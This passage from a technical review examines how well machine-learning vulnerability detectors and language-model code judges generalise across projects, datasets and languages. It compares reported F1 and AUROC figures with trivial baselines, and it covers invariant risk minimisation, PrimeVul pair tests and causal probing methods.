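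The scores on QEMU are probably no better than chance. Across Devign, which consists of FFmpeg and QEMU, 45.6% of functions are vulnerable. The 10% of functions that the classifiers ranked highest contained 9.6% to 10.5% of the vulnerable ones, compared with 10% expected from a random ranking. Almost nothing the classifiers learned from FFmpeg, whether from names or anything else, helped on QEMU.

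The kinds of bugs also affect transfer. *Explaining the Contributing Factors for Vulnerability Detection in Machine Learning* (2024) reports over 400 experiments on 17 Java projects. Transfer between application domains depended on how much the typical signs of a vulnerability differed between them, though the comparison covered only three domains.

### CausalVul on another dataset

Rahman and colleagues trained CausalVul on Devign and tested it on Big-Vul, leaving out the overlapping FFmpeg functions. They also trained it on Big-Vul and tested it on Devign. The table gives F1 scores, shown as a range where the six ways of choosing companions produced different scores. The last row is calculated.

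| Network | Devign → Big-Vul, ordinary | Devign → Big-Vul, CausalVul | Big-Vul → Devign, ordinary | Big-Vul → Devign, CausalVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.11 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.08 | 0.15–0.18 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10–0.14 |
| UniXcoder | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.11–0.21 |
| Always "vulnerable" | 0.11 | – | 0.63 | – |

Rahman and colleagues report improvements of up to 200%, based on UniXcoder's rise from 0.07 to 0.21. They also claim improvements of up to 100% for models trained on Devign, but the largest rise in their results for those models is 20%, from 0.10 to 0.12.

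A model that always answers "vulnerable" has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of functions that are vulnerable, so its F1 score is 2p/(1 + p). That share is 45.9% in Devign's standard test set and 5.6% in Big-Vul, which gives the F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.11 in the table. Leaving out FFmpeg may change the Big-Vul score slightly.

On Devign, UniXcoder's best score is a third of the score for giving the same answer every time. On Big-Vul, the networks do about as well as that baseline, and the best of them beats it by 0.02.

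The low scores on Devign may largely reflect the change in label rates. If a share p of functions is vulnerable and a model flags a share q at random, its F1 score is 2pq/(p + q). On Devign, flagging 4% of functions at random gives 0.07 and flagging 14% gives 0.21. CausalVul could therefore have tripled UniXcoder's score just by flagging more functions.

A model trained on Big-Vul learns that vulnerabilities are rare. If the datasets differed only in their share of vulnerable functions, a Devign function that the model gave a 6.7% probability of being vulnerable would in fact have an even chance. At the usual threshold of 50%, the model would still classify it as harmless. Lowering the threshold would correct this without any causal method. A ranking measure such as AUROC would show whether CausalVul also separates vulnerable functions from harmless ones better, but Rahman and colleagues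 report only F1 for these tests.

Other claims about generalisation also need to be compared with a trivial baseline. *Data and Context Matter* (2025) cites an earlier study in which F1 fell from 49% on familiar projects to 9.4% on unseen ones. It reports F1 scores of at least 64.8% on unfamiliar code after training on cleaner, more varied and balanced data. If the test data were also balanced, a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have an F1 score of 66.7%.

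### A penalty against project-specific shortcuts

Li and colleagues, who used Cond-Idf to measure how project-specific a word is, also tried to make CodeBERT rely less on such words. Their method, batch partition regularisation (BPR), encourages the network to give programs with similar logic similar representations.

BPR first calculates a similarity κ for every pair of training programs. In vulnerability detection, κ compares paths through the two control-flow graphs. In type inference, it compares the words next to each variable in the syntax tree. BPR then sorts the programs so that similar ones end up in the same training batch. For each pair in a batch with the same label, it adds the penalty

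κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) · d(zᵢ, zⱼ),

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the network's vectors for the two programs, and d is small when they point in the same direction. The more similar the logic, the more a difference between the vectors costs.

Li and colleagues combined BPR with either adversarial training or gradient reversal. Gradient reversal trains the network so that a second classifier can't recover the biased words from the network's vectors. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The rewritten programs are adversarial versions of code from the unseen projects.

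| Training of CodeBERT | Vulnerabilities: familiar projects | Unseen projects | Unseen, rewritten | Types: familiar projects | Unseen projects | Unseen, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7 | 64.0 | 61.5 | 62.9 | 51.2 | 39.8 |
| Gradient reversal | 81.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 | 61.1 | 51.3 | 39.9 |
| Gradient reversal and BPR | 82.3 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 63.0 | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Adversarial training | 82.1 | 64.5 | 63.3 | 63.1 | 54.0 | 54.6 |
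| Adversarial training and BPR | 82.8 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 55.7 |

In vulnerability detection, the rewrites lowered ordinary CodeBERT's score by 2.5 points. Adversarial training and BPR eliminated that drop, but they raised accuracy on unseen projects by only 0.7 points. The gap between familiar and unseen projects grew slightly, from 17.7 to 18.0 points.

Type inference shows more transfer, but the gain comes from adversarial training, which raised accuracy on unseen projects by 2.8 points. Adding BPR reduced that gain by half a point. The best models also did better on rewritten programs than on the originals, which is odd because the rewrites were meant to cause errors. Li and colleagues may have searched for the rewrites once, against the ordinary network, and reused them for the other models, which could explain the result.

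Two other methods train a second model on the biased words alone and use its predictions to correct the main model. One, product of experts, cut type-inference accuracy on unseen projects from 51.2% to 25.3%. Li and colleagues think such methods do badly because every program needs names, so samples can't be clearly divided into biased and unbiased ones.

They also give an example of one shortcut replacing another. After adversarial training, CodeBERT no longer ignored the value `false` when inferring the type of `isFatal`, but it relied on the word `stackTrace` and still inferred the wrong type. With BPR, it relied on `false` and inferred the right type. This is a single example, and BPR doesn't prevent such replacements in general, because programs with similar control flow may come from the same project and share its names. A network can then satisfy the penalty by representing those names.

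### How many projects does invariance need?

BPR borrows its principle from invariant risk minimisation, a 2019 training method. The method divides the training data into environments, which for code could be projects, and looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. That representation should exclude names that predict vulnerabilities in one project but not in another.

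With too few projects, however, a combination of shortcuts can pass the test. Suppose the name `ctx` predicts vulnerability only in project A, and `buf` only in project B. Each name alone fails the test, but the sum of the two cues can be equally informative in both projects, so a classifier that uses the sum passes. That classifier then fails on any project where neither name is informative.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a general version of this for linear models. The number of training environments must exceed the number of dimensions along which the unstable features vary. Otherwise, some solution that relies on unstable features passes the test with a lower training loss than the truly invariant classifier, so the method would select the shortcut.

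Devign's two public projects could rule out at most one such feature. Big-Vul covers 348 projects, but programmers use far more than 348 names. This comparison is rough because the theorem assumes normally distributed features and unlimited data from every environment. Big-Vul has only about 11 vulnerabilities per project on average, too few to tell whether a name is equally informative in every project.

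The theorem assumes that every environment has the same share of positive labels, but projects also differ in this share. In Zhou and colleagues' data, it was more than twice as high for Linux as for Wireshark. Different shares do no harm if differences in the functions' code account for them. But Risse and colleagues found that the label often depends on calling code outside the function, and in those cases no representation of the function alone passes the test.

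For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that looks almost perfectly invariant in training but still keeps the shortcut. It uses only the stable features on inputs that resemble those from the training environments. On other inputs it uses all the features, as an ordinary model would. In a sufficiently different environment where the shortcut's correlation with the label has reversed, it is wrong almost every time. The construction proves that the training objective allows such a predictor, but not that a real network would learn it.

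More environments don't always help either. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, studied the simplified version that people use in practice. It minimises

Σₑ [Lₑ(φ) + λ|∇Lₑ(w·φ)|²], with the gradient taken with respect to w at w = 1,

where φ is the model's output, Lₑ is its loss in environment e and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty only checks whether some environment would gain from scaling the output up or down, which is a weaker condition than full invariance.

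Their example has two yes-or-no features, which could stand for a missing check and a suspicious name. The missing check agrees with the label in 90% of cases in every environment. The suspicious name agrees in 80% of cases in one training environment and 75% in the other, but only 10% in a new one. The table gives the squared-error loss.

| Method | Name agrees in 80% | Name agrees in 75% | New environment, 10% |
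|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full invariance | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Simplified version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The simplified version relies on the name even more than ordinary training does. Adding more training environments, however many, would not change this if the name agreed with the label in more than 72% of cases in each. For code, a hundred projects with similar naming may therefore be less useful than a few with very different naming.

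These results describe ideal solutions, and the results for trained networks were less extreme. When Kamath and colleagues reproduced the example with coloured digits, the simplified version did about as well as ordinary training. It did much better than ordinary training in the example that originally motivated the method, where colour was a stronger cue than shape.

### What stricter tests do to the scores

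Even a test on familiar projects can exaggerate what a model has learned if some of the test functions also occur in the training data. Ignoring formatting, Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in Big-Vul's test set were exact copies of functions in its training set. The share was 18.9% in CVEfixes, another collection, but only 0.6% in Devign. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) removed 94% of Big-Vul's entries as "self-identical". Most of these are probably harmless examples that the security commits left unchanged. If so, the figure doesn't mean that 94% of the dataset consists of copies.

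Ding and colleagues' own dataset, PrimeVul, has no such copies. They also split it by date, so a model never trains on code from after the test period. In manual checks of its vulnerable functions, they confirmed 86% or 92% of the labels, depending on the labelling rule. StarCoder2, a seven-billion-parameter model, had an F1 score of 68.26% on Big-Vul and 3.09% on PrimeVul.

PrimeVul's lower share of vulnerable functions, about 3%, explains only a small part of the fall. A detector that finds 70% of vulnerabilities and wrongly flags 2% of harmless functions would have an F1 score of 69% at Big-Vul's share and 59% at PrimeVul's. The choice of training data matters more. Models of the same size fine-tuned on PrimeVul score 18% to 21%, so the 3.09% probably comes from the model trained on Big-Vul. This score is lower than the nearly 6% a detector would get by labelling every PrimeVul function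 vulnerable.

Ding and colleagues propose a measure closer to practical use. They set the detector's threshold so that it flags at most 0.5% of harmless functions, then count the vulnerabilities it misses. They also test models on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, where many shortcuts don't help, and count a pair as correct only if the model classifies both functions correctly.

In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) ran the most extensive test of this kind, prompting 68 language models with one C or C++ function at a time. None of the 68 is among the strongest models of late 2026. The table shows the results for four of them on 1,000 pairs, in percent except for F1. The last row is calculated.

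| Model | Pair correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 0.67 |
| Flags half at random | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0.50 |

GPT-5.2 has one of the highest F1 scores but gets the fewest pairs right, because it flags almost every function. Across seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both functions, but only 0.16 with the share it got right.

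Cichoń and Dmitruk subtract the percentage of pairs a model reverses from the percentage it gets right, because random flagging would produce equal numbers of both. The difference was 22 points for Grok 4.3, 16 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 9 for GPT-5.2, which shows that these models respond to some repairs. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all the models also gave both functions in a pair the same answer more often than independent guesses would, so their verdicts evidently depend mostly on the text the two versions share.

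The function's text may contain more information than the models use in their verdicts. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained linear probes on the internal vectors of 67 models to pick out the vulnerable function in each pair. The median probe was right on 78% of pairs whose functions were nearly equal in length, but on 55% of pairs where the repair had removed code. The probes had mostly learned to recognise the kind of code that repairs add, which helps on these datasets but is not the same as recognising a flaw.

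*TREAT* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 got 90.8% of PrimeVul's pairs right, which is very hard to reconcile with these results. Cichoń and Dmitruk found no model above 18% on their sample of PrimeVul pairs, and the best result they could find in other publications for an untuned model on any public set of pairs was about 22%. They do cite one system that reached 64% on PrimeVul, which uses several agents and first writes a description of how the code should behave. The low scores may therefore reflect the difficulty of judging a function from a single prompt as much as the limits of language models.

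Rahman and colleagues did not test CausalVul on such pairs, and VISION's pairs contained a language model's edits instead of real repairs.

### Do causal signals survive a change of language?

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested a causal method on generated programs. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote solutions to programming problems and then judged their own solutions with a single "Yes" or "No". Both models are far behind the best of late 2026, and their verdicts had a balanced accuracy of only 57% to 74%. The researchers wanted to use signals inside the model to predict, without running tests, whether a verdict was right and whether the program was correct.

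The causal method looks for the part of the model's internal vector that controls the verdict. It takes two programs, a base b and a source s, and copies part of the source's vector into the base's:

h′ = h(b) + RRᵀ(h(s) − h(b)).

The matrix R selects six directions in the vector. If it selected only the first coordinate, a base of (3, 1) and a source of (−2, 5) would give (−2, 1). The model then continues its computation from h′. Training uses only programs that the model had judged correctly, and adjusts R until the model gives the source's verdict instead of the base's.

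Campos and colleagues used these six directions in two ways. Counterfactual simulation copies a program's values along them into 16 fixed base programs and measures how consistently the verdicts on those programs change to match the verdict on the original. The value probe is a simple classifier trained on the six values. They compared both methods with an ordinary probe on the whole vector and with the model's confidence, which is the probability it gave to its own answer. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether a verdict was right. The new-language columns average the results of training in one of Python, C++ and Java and testing in another.

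| Signal | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value probe | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

For Qwen3-Coder, performance dropped much less with the causal methods than with the ordinary probe when the language changed. The value probe beat the best non-causal signal by a statistically significant 0.04 on average. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead.

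The methods carried over less well to a different benchmark. BigCodeBench has practical tasks that call libraries, unlike LiveCodeBench's contest problems. When Campos and colleagues trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench, every trained method for Qwen3-Coder scored between 0.45 and 0.49, below plain confidence at 0.55. In the opposite direction, the causal methods scored 0.68 and 0.70, close to confidence at 0.67, while the ordinary probe scored only 0.52.

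When the causal methods helped, it was because of the directions they learned. Six random directions scored between 0.48 and 0.61 for Qwen3-Coder in a new language, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the learned ones. Copying values between programs did not improve on reading them.

How well a set of directions controlled the model's verdict was also a poor predictor of how useful the set would be. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the values along these directions produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but a probe on those values scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language, no better than a probe on random directions. Such directions cause the model's answer but contain little information about whether that answer is right.

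The causal methods had no advantage in predicting whether the program itself was correct. For Qwen3-Coder in a new language, the value probe and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.81, compared with 0.79 for the ordinary probe and 0.76 for confidence. But in each pair of languages, at least one non-causal signal did about as well, and for gpt-oss the value probe was significantly worse than the best non-causal signal.

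Agreement between several solutions to the same problem was no more reliable. Campos and colleagues measured it with EigenScore, which calculates how widely the solutions' internal vectors spread. EigenScore needs no training, so it has learned nothing that a shift could invalidate. But it scored only 0.50 on LiveCodeBench at predicting whether Qwen3-Coder would solve a problem in at least half of its attempts, while confidence scored 0.88.

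Much of the success in predicting correct programs came from recognising difficult problems. In a new language, the methods scored between 0.67 and 0.81 over all programs, but only 0.58 to 0.64 when ranking solutions to the same problem. In the probe's training language, a probe that read Qwen3-Coder's internal vector before the model wrote any code scored 0.89, as high as the probe with access to the finished program.
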